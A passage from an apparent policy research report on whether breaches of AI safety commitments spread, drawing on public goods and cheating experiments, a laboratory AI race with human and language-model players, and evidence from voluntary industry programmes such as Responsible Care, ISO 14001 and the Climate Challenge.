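Simulations showed that contributions can fall even without free riders. When every simulated player gave exactly what it expected the others to give, contributions stayed close to 8 tokens. When the players followed the students' real tables, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. They also fell when all players were identical and behaved like the average student, who gave about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 times the others' average. If such players expect each round to repeat the last, contributions go from 8 to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and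 settle at about 1.7.

The 23% of students who always gave zero pull the average down. Without them, the multiplier would rise from 0.425 to about 0.55, but contributions would still fall from 8 to about 2.8. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that "the presence of free riders just speeds up the decline."

Safety standards could also slip without a visible defector, if every developer looked at the tests its rivals ran and did slightly less. An observer who then found one clear breach might blame it for a general decline that was already under way. This possibility makes it harder to test the theory that visible defectors erode safety commitments.

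The guesses also show how quickly people change their expectations, the fourth event in the chain from one breach to many. Expectations move noticeably after one bad round but don't collapse. A student's new guess was approximately 0.57 times the old guess plus 0.42 times the average the others had just given. Someone who expected an average of 10 tokens, then saw two of the three others give 10 and one give nothing, would expect about 8.6 in the next round. If all three gave nothing, the guess would fall to 5.8.

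### The effect of a visible cheat

The students in Zurich saw only their group's total, so they couldn't tell one free rider from three people who had each held back a little. Their reactions are weak evidence of how people respond to a known offender.

Kerr and colleagues (2009), in *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?*, started from evidence that a few uncooperative people influence a group more than an equal number of cooperative ones. In two studies, they examined how a person's willingness to cooperate changed with the likely number of uncooperative members, and whether it helped if the group threatened to exclude them. The threat stopped participants from following a few bad examples, but it could not offset a large number of them, such as a majority. It may work better in smaller groups.

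The small number of leading AI developers is encouraging if only one of them defects. But exclusion hurts a defector only if membership is valuable. A participant who is expelled loses the benefits of cooperation, while an AI company that its rivals drop from a safety forum can keep selling its models.

A group with selfish members may do badly just because those members give little. *One bad apple?* (de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, 2014) tested whether selfish members also change how the others behave, measuring each participant's type before assigning groups. Conditional cooperators gave less when grouped with selfish players, and the effect grew with the number of selfish players. It made no difference whether participants knew the mix of types in their group, perhaps because people respond to what others do and learn little more from a description of them.

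It may also matter who the offender is. Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, had students solve number puzzles and pay themselves for each one they said they had solved. An actor among them claimed to have finished impossibly early and left with the full reward. Students cheated more if the actor seemed to attend their own university, but less if he seemed to attend a rival one. In a second experiment, the actor only asked a question about cheating, and the students cheated less. The increase in cheating evidently came from seeing one of their own cheat and get away with it, rather than from being reminded that cheating was possible.

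These results need independent confirmation, because related work has had problems. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated many laboratories to repeat an earlier experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, which used the same kind of puzzle and found that students cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. The repeat did not find this effect. In 2021, the journal PNAS retracted another paper on honesty that Gino and Ariely had written with others, after outside researchers found fabricated data in one of its experiments. Both episodes are reasons not to rely heavily on the 2009 study alone, though neither shows that anything is wrong with it.

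In *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) studied whether people follow their peers even without a strategic reason to. Peers' behavior had no effect on a participant's earnings, so nobody had to copy a violation to protect their own earnings. Compliance eroded quickly among participants with no social connection to their peers, because they followed the peers who broke the norm and ignored those who kept it. When participants felt closer to their peers, they followed good examples as well as bad ones, and the erosion stopped.

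Closeness made people more likely to copy a cheat in the puzzle experiment, and here it also gave honest people some influence. If these findings apply to AI developers, a breach by a fellow signatory should do more damage than the same conduct by a company that never signed, and a signatory that keeps its word should be able to limit that damage. Among companies that regard each other as strangers, a broken promise would still weaken the standard, but keeping one would do little to support it.

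### Punishment and its misuse

In the experiments described so far, participants could respond to a free rider only by giving less themselves, which also hurt everyone else in the group. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let participants pay after each round to reduce the earnings of specific members of their group. Participants punished free riders heavily, even though they gained nothing material from it, and the punishment was heavier the further someone had fallen below the group's standard. With this option, contributions rose instead of declining, and groups that kept the same members came close to full cooperation.

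In Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), students punished free riders even though they could not benefit from any later improvement in those people's behavior. The 240 students played in groups that changed so that nobody met the same person twice, and a student could spend one unit of money to take three from somebody else. Contributions increased when students could punish each other. This punishment is more generous than that in the cartel model, where firms start a price war because their own future profits depend on it.

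People also sometimes punish those who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran a public goods game with punishment in 16 cities. In some cities, participants often punished people who gave more than they did, and the option to punish raised cooperation much less. Such punishment was more common in societies where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. Some punishers may have been taking revenge for earlier penalties, while others may have resented people who made them look bad. A cautious AI developer could face something similar if it delayed a model and rivals accused it of scaremongering.

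Rival companies are also less able to punish each other than these students were. A student could pay a small, known amount to take three times as much from an offender. A developer can criticise a rival publicly or stop sharing information with it, but neither is as dependable as the penalties that made pledges work in Han and colleagues' model.

### Contagion among firms

Companies, unlike students playing for pocket money, have shareholders and lawyers. Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) studied companies directly in *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*. Earnings management means arranging the accounts to make profits look better than they are. When a company has to correct its published accounts, it announces a restatement, and other companies learn what it did.

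In a study of 2,376 financial restatements from 1997 to 2008, companies became more likely to start managing their earnings after another company in the same industry or area announced a restatement. This effect was absent if the restating company had faced a class-action lawsuit or enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Companies in the same industry often have the same troubles, so several might manipulate their accounts in a bad year without copying each other. The role of enforcement makes this explanation less likely, because a slump would tempt companies whether or not a regulator had disciplined one of their peers. Still, the comparison is not an experiment, because regulators and lawyers choose their targets. They may pick the most serious cases, which other companies may be reluctant to copy even without punishment.

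The finding also suggests a change to the third event in the chain from one breach to many, in which the defector appears to gain from the breach. A company that restates its accounts has just admitted that it misreported its profits, so it hardly appears to have gained. But its peers can learn that others manage earnings too, and that the consequences may be bearable. A developer that breaks a safety promise might likewise set an example just by suffering no harm.

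### A laboratory race between AI companies

Only one of these experiments with human participants was about AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and asked them to act for a company in a technological race against one competitor. Many failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or dropped out, so the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Han is also the lead author of the model of pledges with penalties.

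In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A Safe move took a company forward by one step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The players then saw each other's choices, progress, points and accumulated risk.

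The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. For example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half of the rounds of the 60% version faced a 30% risk.

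For players who stick to one choice throughout a race of average length, these rules give the following expected points:

| Player's choice | Rival is always Safe | Rival is always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the rival, as in an assurance game, though at 90% the gain from matching an Unsafe rival is very small. These are the two conditions in which one player's defection could plausibly cause another's. Real players could also change plans during the race, which gives them better options than either fixed plan.

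Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but 56% of moves were Unsafe in both versions. They also expected people's taste for risk to affect their play, but the gamble each participant picked before the race did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The six gambles ranged from a sure payment to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points.

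The researchers added the 10% version later, when they saw that many people opened with an Unsafe move and then reacted to their competitor. The share of Unsafe moves was higher in that version, at 64%. The difference is hard to interpret because South Africans made up 67 of the 97 people in the 10% version but 24 of the 105 in the 60% version. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics, the maximum risk had no statistically significant effect.

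People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their competitor had done so in the previous round. This result matters most for understanding how defection spreads, but it came from unplanned analyses. In the two fullest versions of the regression, a competitor's Unsafe move raised the log-odds of an Unsafe reply by 0.64 and 0.61, which nearly doubles the odds. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half of the time would now choose it about 65% of the time. These figures apply to players whose own last move was Safe. The effect was apparently larger for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, but the evidence for the difference is weak.

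The size of the effect depends on the method. The researchers also ran their preregistered mixed-effects regression, which allows each pair to have its own general tendency towards Unsafe moves. In that regression, the estimate falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). The person in the example would go from 50% to 57%. Some of the apparent reaction to the competitor may therefore reflect differences between pairs, although this correction can go too far when each pair plays only about nine rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates do not isolate the effect of one move on the next, because both players' choices depend on everything that happened before.

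The paper's title emphasizes falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. After a round in which both players had been Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This relationship was barely significant in one of the full regressions (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For players whose last move had been Unsafe, the estimated relationship was slightly in the opposite direction.

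The data cannot show why people reacted to their competitors. They might have wanted to keep pace or to get even with someone who had taken advantage of them, or they might have decided that choosing Unsafe was normal in this game. The reason matters for policy because a developer that fears losing ground might keep its safeguards if it had a secure lead, but one that had merely lost respect for the rule would not.

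To interpret the results, the researchers built a model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the competitor's last move. When players strongly favour strategies with higher payoffs, always Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, opening with Unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and opening with Safe and then copying does best at 90%. The model reproduces the general pattern of the data, but it fits best when players hardly favour the higher-payoff strategies. It shows that copying can be a sensible way to play, but offers only slight evidence that the participants were copying.

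Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to safety commitments. Nobody had promised to be Safe, so an Unsafe move broke no commitment and did not damage anyone's reputation. The setback also affected only the company that had taken the risk. A person who knew that an Unsafe move could harm the competitor or the public might hesitate more, or might see less point in being careful alone.

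### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, who again included Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same two-player race against copies of themselves. They first reran the regression on the human data and got almost the same estimate for the competitor's last move, 0.606 instead of 0.607. This confirms the calculation but isn't a replication, because it uses the same participants.

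The models differed enormously in how often they chose Unsafe during the first five rounds:

| Player | Share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but played differently. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each type of player to predict its Unsafe moves from five facts about the race, and measured how much each fact contributed. The competitor's last move accounted for 48% of the total for humans and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 4% for GPT-5-nano. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 43%, though it probably wasn't reacting strongly to its competitor. It almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its competitor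 was a copy that did the same, so the competitor's last move only showed whether the maximum risk was low or high.

Instructions affected how the models played far more than anything a competitor did. Changing the instructions' one-sentence description of the company's executive from the most cautious version to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

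It is also unclear how well such models understand the race. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Its choices could also change when the researchers described the same game in different words.

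The team also ran races with three, four and five players, which are closer to the real AI industry, but only for two OpenAI models in the main comparison. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as competitors were added. Larger groups also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so even a clear trend would have been hard to explain.

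These results are a poor guide to how companies behave, and Pham and colleagues say the game does not capture the full structure of AI developers. The results are more useful as a warning that whether cooperation lasts in a simulated industry could depend on which model plays the companies and how the instructions are worded.

### From participants to boards

Defection could be less contagious among boards and chief executives than among the participants in these experiments. The participants were mostly anonymous and could not talk to each other, whereas AI companies know who their competitors are, meet them at summits and will deal with them for years. A company that drops a safeguard also has to answer to customers, employees and sometimes regulators. Changing a published policy takes time, so a company is less able to retaliate quickly than a participant whose next round starts a minute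 later.

Other differences point the opposite way. A student who gives 10 tokens to the group loses 6, while a developer that holds back a model for months could lose a lot of revenue. Directors also have duties to their company that may make it hard to justify a sacrifice for the common good when competitors refuse to make it. Executives, unlike students, usually have to explain a generous decision to people who did not share the impulse behind it.

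Boards also decide as groups, and groups may be less kind than their members. Naked Capitalism (2019) republished an account of experiments with 1,679 adolescents in Uganda and 630 in Slovakia, in which randomly formed teams of three were more willing to harm outsiders than people who decided alone. Randomly grouped teenagers differ greatly from experienced directors, but the result is a reason not to assume that a committee will restrain its most competitive member.

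The two motives for following a defector probably don't apply equally to companies. Students in the one-shot public goods game could not earn more by cooperating conditionally, so they must have been motivated by something like a sense of fairness. It is uncertain how much that motive affects a company's decisions. Matching a rival to keep it from pulling ahead requires only an interest in winning, which companies certainly have. The AI race experiment mixes the two motives, so it cannot show how strongly executives would react if they cared only about their market position.

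Accounting fraud is the closest comparison because it involves real executives with large sums at stake. But managing earnings can be illegal, and a company that copies its peers risks the prosecution that deterred others. A developer that openly rewrites a voluntary safety framework usually breaks no law, so there may be no regulator to punish the first to do so and deter others.

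## Costly membership and the record of voluntary programmes in other industries

Every company must follow accounting rules, but each can choose whether to join a voluntary programme, and the programme's requirements affect that choice. A programme that requires almost nothing may include defectors from its first day, before any member could have copied another. Chemical makers, electric utilities and ski resorts have run voluntary environmental programmes, and researchers have compared what members and non-members did.

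### How a price sorts firms

Suppose that customers and regulators would like to know which firms are careful but cannot see inside them. Membership of a safety programme tells them if careful firms gain by joining and careless firms would lose. In symbols, the condition is

*c*₁ < *B* < *c*₂,

where *B* is the benefit of membership, *c*₁ is what joining costs a careful firm and *c*₂ is what it costs a careless one. The costs can differ because a careful firm already does much of what the programme requires. Suppose that membership is worth 10:

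| What members must do | Cost to a careful firm | Cost to a careless firm | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a statement of principles | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Run safety tests that an auditor checks | 4 | 15 | Only the careful firm |
| Run the tests and delay every product by six months | 12 | 25 | Neither |

Outsiders can't use a statement of principles to tell careful firms from careless ones, because any firm can issue one. The six-month delay keeps careless firms out but also drives careful ones away. Of the three requirements, only the audited tests keep careless firms out without driving careful ones away.

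Membership can become so valuable that it no longer shows which firms are careful. If it became worth 16, perhaps because a government would buy only from members, the careless firm would join the audited programme too. Outsiders could no longer tell the two firms apart, but the careless firm would now be running safety tests. A programme can therefore do good by changing how its members behave, even when membership doesn't distinguish careful firms from careless ones.

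All this assumes that the careless firm has to run the tests once it has joined. If it can join and ignore them, it pays only for appearances, *f*, plus the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection *p* times the penalty *S*. It stays out only if

*f* + *pS* > *B*.

If a careless firm pays 1 to join (*f*), membership is worth 10 to it (*B*) and the penalty for cheating is 20 (*S*), the programme has to catch more than 45% of cheats to make cheating unprofitable. With no penalty, the firm pays 1 for a membership worth 10, however strict the written rules are.

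*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes voluntary programmes as clubs. A club offers a benefit, called a club good, that many members can enjoy at once and that the club can withhold from outsiders. In an environmental programme, this benefit is the programme's good name. A firm can reduce its pollution without joining, but a share in the good name might persuade it to do more than it would have done alone. However, every member shares in the good name, including those that do nothing to earn it.

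Careless members can erode the value of membership. Suppose membership is worth 10 to each firm when all members are careful, and its value is proportional to the share of members that are careful. Six careful firms each pay 4 to meet the requirements, while each careless firm pays 1 to pretend to meet them. Once nine careless firms have joined, 40% of members are careful, so membership is worth 4 and the careful firms only break even. A tenth careless firm lowers the value to 3.75, and the careful firms do better by leaving. Once they leave, membership is worth nothing, so the careless firms have no reason to stay either.

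Here the programme unravels without any careful firm copying a careless one or losing business to it. Some safeguards may outlast the programme, because firms that leave will still keep any that pay for themselves.

The economist Laurence Iannaccone studied a more extreme kind of costly membership in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992). Strict religious groups and communes often forbid things that seem harmless, such as certain foods, clothes or entertainments. A congregation is more rewarding when the others take part with enthusiasm, so people who seldom attend free ride on those who do. Iannaccone argued that the prohibitions reduce this problem. They put off people who would have joined half-heartedly, and they make life outside the group less attractive to members, who then put more into the group. Committed members can be better off despite the restrictions because the group is much livelier.

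In Iannaccone's account, a group can screen people by making the same demand of everyone, because people differ in how much they want what the group offers. This may not work for companies. A large, careless company with a bad reputation might want membership more than any other, and a flat fee would not keep it out. To screen for care, a programme needs demands that cost careful firms less to meet, or penalties that fall mainly on careless ones.

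### Responsible Care

The chemical industry set up the best-studied programme of this kind. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for what careless ones did. Nash examined the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged only in industries that the public and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

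In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they prescribed activities rather than results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could choose by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company might have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year in a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the terms used above, *pS* was close to zero.

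King and Lenox studied who joined and whether members improved. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted chemicals by toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest of the industry. They also polluted more, both because they worked in dirtier branches of the industry and because they were dirtier than other firms in the same branch. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but a firm with a pollution problem may also join because it wants help.

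Members did not improve faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler of two analyses, and the difference was not statistically significant in the other, which compared each firm before and after it joined or left. The industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions during the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms outside it. If so, it helped to reduce the industry's emissions by putting pressure on non-members.

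The findings are weakest where they compare each firm with itself before and after its membership changed, because few firms changed status. Membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms between 1990 and 1996. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. Emissions were only one concern of the codes, which also covered areas such as accidents and transport.

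Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, re-examined the programme using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of firm that joins, they looked for circumstances that make a firm more likely to join without directly changing a given plant's pollution. In an example from their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, local pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey would give the whole company more reason to join, but would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

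With this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants of non-members. Pollution across all plants was falling by 4% a year, so joining offset about four years of that decline. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume that a company that cleans up in New Jersey does not apply the lessons in Louisiana, and the method fails if it does.

The draft used 2,735 plants and reached a milder conclusion. Before any correction for which firms joined, members' plants emitted roughly 20% more per employee than non-members' plants. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. These figures suggest that Responsible Care mostly attracted firms that already had trouble with pollution, while the published figures suggest that it also led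 members to pollute more. Neither version supports the idea that membership reduced pollution.

The programme seems to have done better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found fewer accidents at members' plants. This may be because an accident stops production and attracts press coverage, so the company that causes it bears more of the damage, whereas extra emissions within the legal limits usually cost a company little.

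### Ski resorts and other trade associations

In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes. They found less evidence of adverse selection where an association was willing to expel members that broke its code. This fits the cheating condition, since expulsion makes *S* larger. But with only four programmes, it is hard to separate the effect of the threat of expulsion from that of other differences between the industries. Members also faced pressure other than sanctions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2009) that Lenox and Nash also described meetings where members compared their progress, which made managers uncomfortable if their firms lagged behind.

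The American ski industry's Sustainable Slopes programme required even less of its members than Responsible Care did. It had 177 member resorts but no outside oversight, specific performance standards or sanctions, High Country News reported in *Ski areas green image not backed by action*. Rivera and De Leon (2004) studied the programme's first years among resorts in the western United States in *Is Greener Whiter?* and found that members were more likely than non-members to get poor marks on an environmental scorecard.

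A coalition of conservation groups compiled that scorecard, and the industry objected to its use. According to SAM Magazine's *Academics, areas differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004), the researchers replied that no other third-party information existed. The objection has some force, because campaigners might give low marks to a resort that plans to expand, and such a resort would have a particular reason to want a green label. The marks also date from 2001 and 2002, soon after the programme began, so they provide little evidence of whether resorts became worse after joining.

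### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied the Climate Challenge, a programme that electric utilities set up with the US Department of Energy in the hope of avoiding regulation. Each utility chose its own target for reducing greenhouse gases by 2000 and reported its progress every year. Utilities faced no penalty for missing their targets and could leave at any time.

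The sample covers 132 utilities that generated 61% of the country's electricity. Of these, 62 joined at a ceremony in March 1995 that Vice President Al Gore attended, 21 joined later and 49 never did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all. They then used those estimates to explain each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

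Utilities that joined early reduced their emissions significantly more than non-members, but late joiners and members as a whole did not. The early joiners were better known, belonged more often to the trade association and operated in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They had also spent more on pollution controls before the programme started. Late joiners had spent less than even the utilities that stayed out.

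Utilities that joined late had good reasons to sign but little reason to act. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. In October 1996, the Department of Energy announced that members had already promised almost half of the cuts the United States had committed to at the 1992 world environmental summit. A utility that joined after that could avoid bad publicity without worrying that its inaction would make the programme look like a failure.

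The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Taken literally, they imply that a typical early joiner cut its emissions by 70% in the four years to 2000, from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, though utilities in the sample got more than three quarters of their power from fossil fuels. There were only 21 late joiners, so the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. Early joiners also faced more political pressure, so they might have cut their emissions without any programme.

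The early joiners matter more for the theory that defection spreads, because they reduced their emissions more than outsiders did, even though they shared a label with companies that did little. To explain why they tolerated these free riders, Delmas and Montes-Sancho drew on Lenox (2006), *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*. Some members may accept free riders because the programme would collapse if they themselves left. A well-known utility under political pressure would lose more from that collapse than from sharing its good reputation.

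The chemical industry behaved similarly. King and Lenox found no evidence that clean firms left Responsible Care to avoid being associated with dirty ones, although the programme had gone for years without expelling anyone. In the example with six careful firms, by contrast, ten careless members were enough to drive the careful ones out, but that example assumes that outsiders can tell how many members are careless and value the label less accordingly. If the public cannot tell one chemical company from another, a careless member harms the careful ones much less in the short run, and a company as large as DuPont may find it worthwhile to support the industry's reputation almost alone.

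### An audited programme

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. Unlike Responsible Care before its reform, it offers certification by outside auditors, who return every year. Companies can instead declare that they meet the standard, so only those that seek a certificate have to be audited. In the early 2000s, setting up the required system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, according to figures that Potoski and Prakash cite.

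Potoski and Prakash compared 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 had certificates by the end of 2001. On average, the facilities were breaking air pollution rules in 11.4% of the months in 2000 and 2001. After allowing for differences between facilities that sought certificates and those that didn't, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced this share by 7.7 percentage points, or about one month a year.

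Facilities with higher emissions were more likely, up to a point, to seek ISO 14001 certification. So were those that had broken the rules about half of the time in 1995 and 1996, compared with facilities that had a perfect record or were always in breach. ISO 14001 therefore helped firms with problems improve more than it recognised firms that were already doing well. By the same reasoning, King and Lenox's finding that dirtier firms joined Responsible Care does not prove that the programme was bound to fail; it failed in that those firms did not catch up.

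The estimate's weak point is its assumption that emissions affect a facility's compliance only by making certification more likely. Potoski and Prakash use this assumption to separate the effect of certification from the choice to seek it, and defend it by arguing that American air pollution rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than quantities. Compliance is also easier to improve than the measure used for Responsible Care, because a company can get its permits in order without emitting less. The two results therefore do not prove that an audit would have reduced the chemical industry's pollution.

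They also had no direct evidence that the audits caused the improvement. They thought that audits deterred deliberate violations, while the management system helped firms that had broken rules out of ignorance. Apart from the yearly audit, the standard provided no obvious way to punish a certified firm that fell short.

King and Lenox point to a stronger case, studied by the political scientist Joseph Rees. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its own members. Rees considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Its members were also few and faced limited economic competition, so they lost less by being careful than an AI developer might. In *The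 Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often on third parties to check them.

The chemical industry eventually moved in this direction. In 2005, 16 years after the programme began, Responsible Care started to require independent certification of every member, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The association made membership more demanding when it could have let the programme lapse. A voluntary scheme with a bad record can evidently be repaired, at least if its members still need the public's goodwill.

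### Careless when they joined, or careless afterwards

Poor results in a voluntary programme can mean that careless firms joined, or that members became careless once they saw others go unpunished. Only the second explanation involves visible defectors. It is easy to confuse with moral hazard, which *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists with adverse selection and free riding as a threat to such programmes. Moral hazard arises when protection makes people less careful. A chemical company, for example, might relax because membership shields it from criticism, regardless of what other members do.

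The studies differ in how far they can separate these explanations:

- The comparisons of ski resorts and of four trade associations mainly show who belonged. A poor member may have been just as poor before it joined.
- King and Lenox could follow the same firms before and after joining, but too few firms joined or left to give a precise answer.
- Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, and Potoski and Prakash, correct for the choice to join, so they can estimate what membership itself did. Their answers depend on assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm.
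- Delmas and Montes-Sancho make a similar correction, and their split between early and late joiners shows that one programme can contain both committed and symbolic members.

None of these studies can distinguish moral hazard from imitation, because none measured what members knew about each other. A proper test would identify when some members learned that another had broken the code without consequence, and check whether they then did worse than members that had not learned of it. The study of financial restatements came closer to such a test, because each restatement had a date.

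In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft, membership had the worst effect on plants that had been relatively clean, while some of the dirtiest plants improved a little. This convergence is compatible with imitation, in which managers of clean plants saw how little other members were doing and reduced their own efforts. It could also have occurred because clean plants could increase their pollution more before anyone complained. Public goods experiments make the first explanation plausible, but the plant data do not favour it over the second.

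The change in membership over time is harder to reconcile with a rapid chain of defections. Responsible Care kept growing through the 1990s despite its free riders, and the Climate Challenge ran for its full term. If imitation occurred in these programmes, it lowered effort among companies that remained members, so the programmes still looked healthy from outside and the decline would not have shown up in resignations.

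### What the AI pledges cost to sign

The White House commitments of 2023 fail the separating condition because signing was about as easy for a careless company as for a careful one. It required no audit, fee or proof of past conduct, and both kinds of company could stand beside the president. Several companies could sign and carry on as before. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 four months earlier, so the promise to report on new models required little new work from it. Palantir mainly builds software around other companies' models, so the promises about frontier models hardly applied to it.

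The White House list of signatories also did not set anyone apart. Potoski and Prakash note that a club does little to distinguish its members once everyone belongs, and by July 2024 most of the large American developers had signed. Because nearly everyone joined, the list was as uninformative as it would have been under adverse selection, the more usual worry.

The Seoul commitments required each signatory to publish a safety framework. Writing one costs little for a company that spends billions on computing, and signatories chose their own thresholds, much as the utilities chose their own targets. Even so, six signatories still had no framework in December 2025. They remained on the list of signatories, so publishing a framework is a better sign than signing that a developer took the promise seriously. It is an imperfect sign, because several of the six were small companies, for which writing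 a framework takes up a larger share of the staff and whose models may have been far from any dangerous threshold.

The pause commitment reverses the separating condition, because it costs less for developers that do not intend to keep it. Suppose that a pause would cost a developer 100 and that there is a 10% chance of ever having to make one. Signing then has an expected cost of 10 for a developer that intends to keep its word, unless it would have paused anyway. A developer that plans to rewrite the promise expects to lose almost nothing, apart from some embarrassment. If signing had been worth only 5, it would have attracted developers that planned to rewrite the promise and deterred those that expected keeping it to cost 10. Careful developers signed too, presumably because the benefit was larger or because a pause seemed remote in May 2024.

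Later requirements demanded more of developers. California's Senate Bill 53 applies whether or not a developer has signed anything, so it cannot reveal who is careful, but it makes pretending to be careful more expensive. The European Union's code of practice remains optional. Meta's decision to stay out suggests that the code was demanding enough to matter, but it does not show that Meta was careless, since a company may also decline because it expects little benefit from joining or dislikes the terms.

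Stopping work is harder to fake than promising to stop. OpenAI gave up time that a competitor could use when it paused part of its training in August 2026, and a developer that cared only about appearances would have had a strong reason to avoid that. A pause is still an imperfect signal of caution, because a company with a comfortable lead can pause more easily than an equally careful company that is struggling to keep up.

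## How well AI developers have kept their commitments

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows how one company handled one promise, but most commitments never face such an obvious test. Researchers outside the companies have therefore tried to measure compliance by reading the documents that developers publish. Rivals could have read the same documents, so the results also give a rough idea of which breaches they could have noticed.

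### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and gave a company one point for each indicator it met. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

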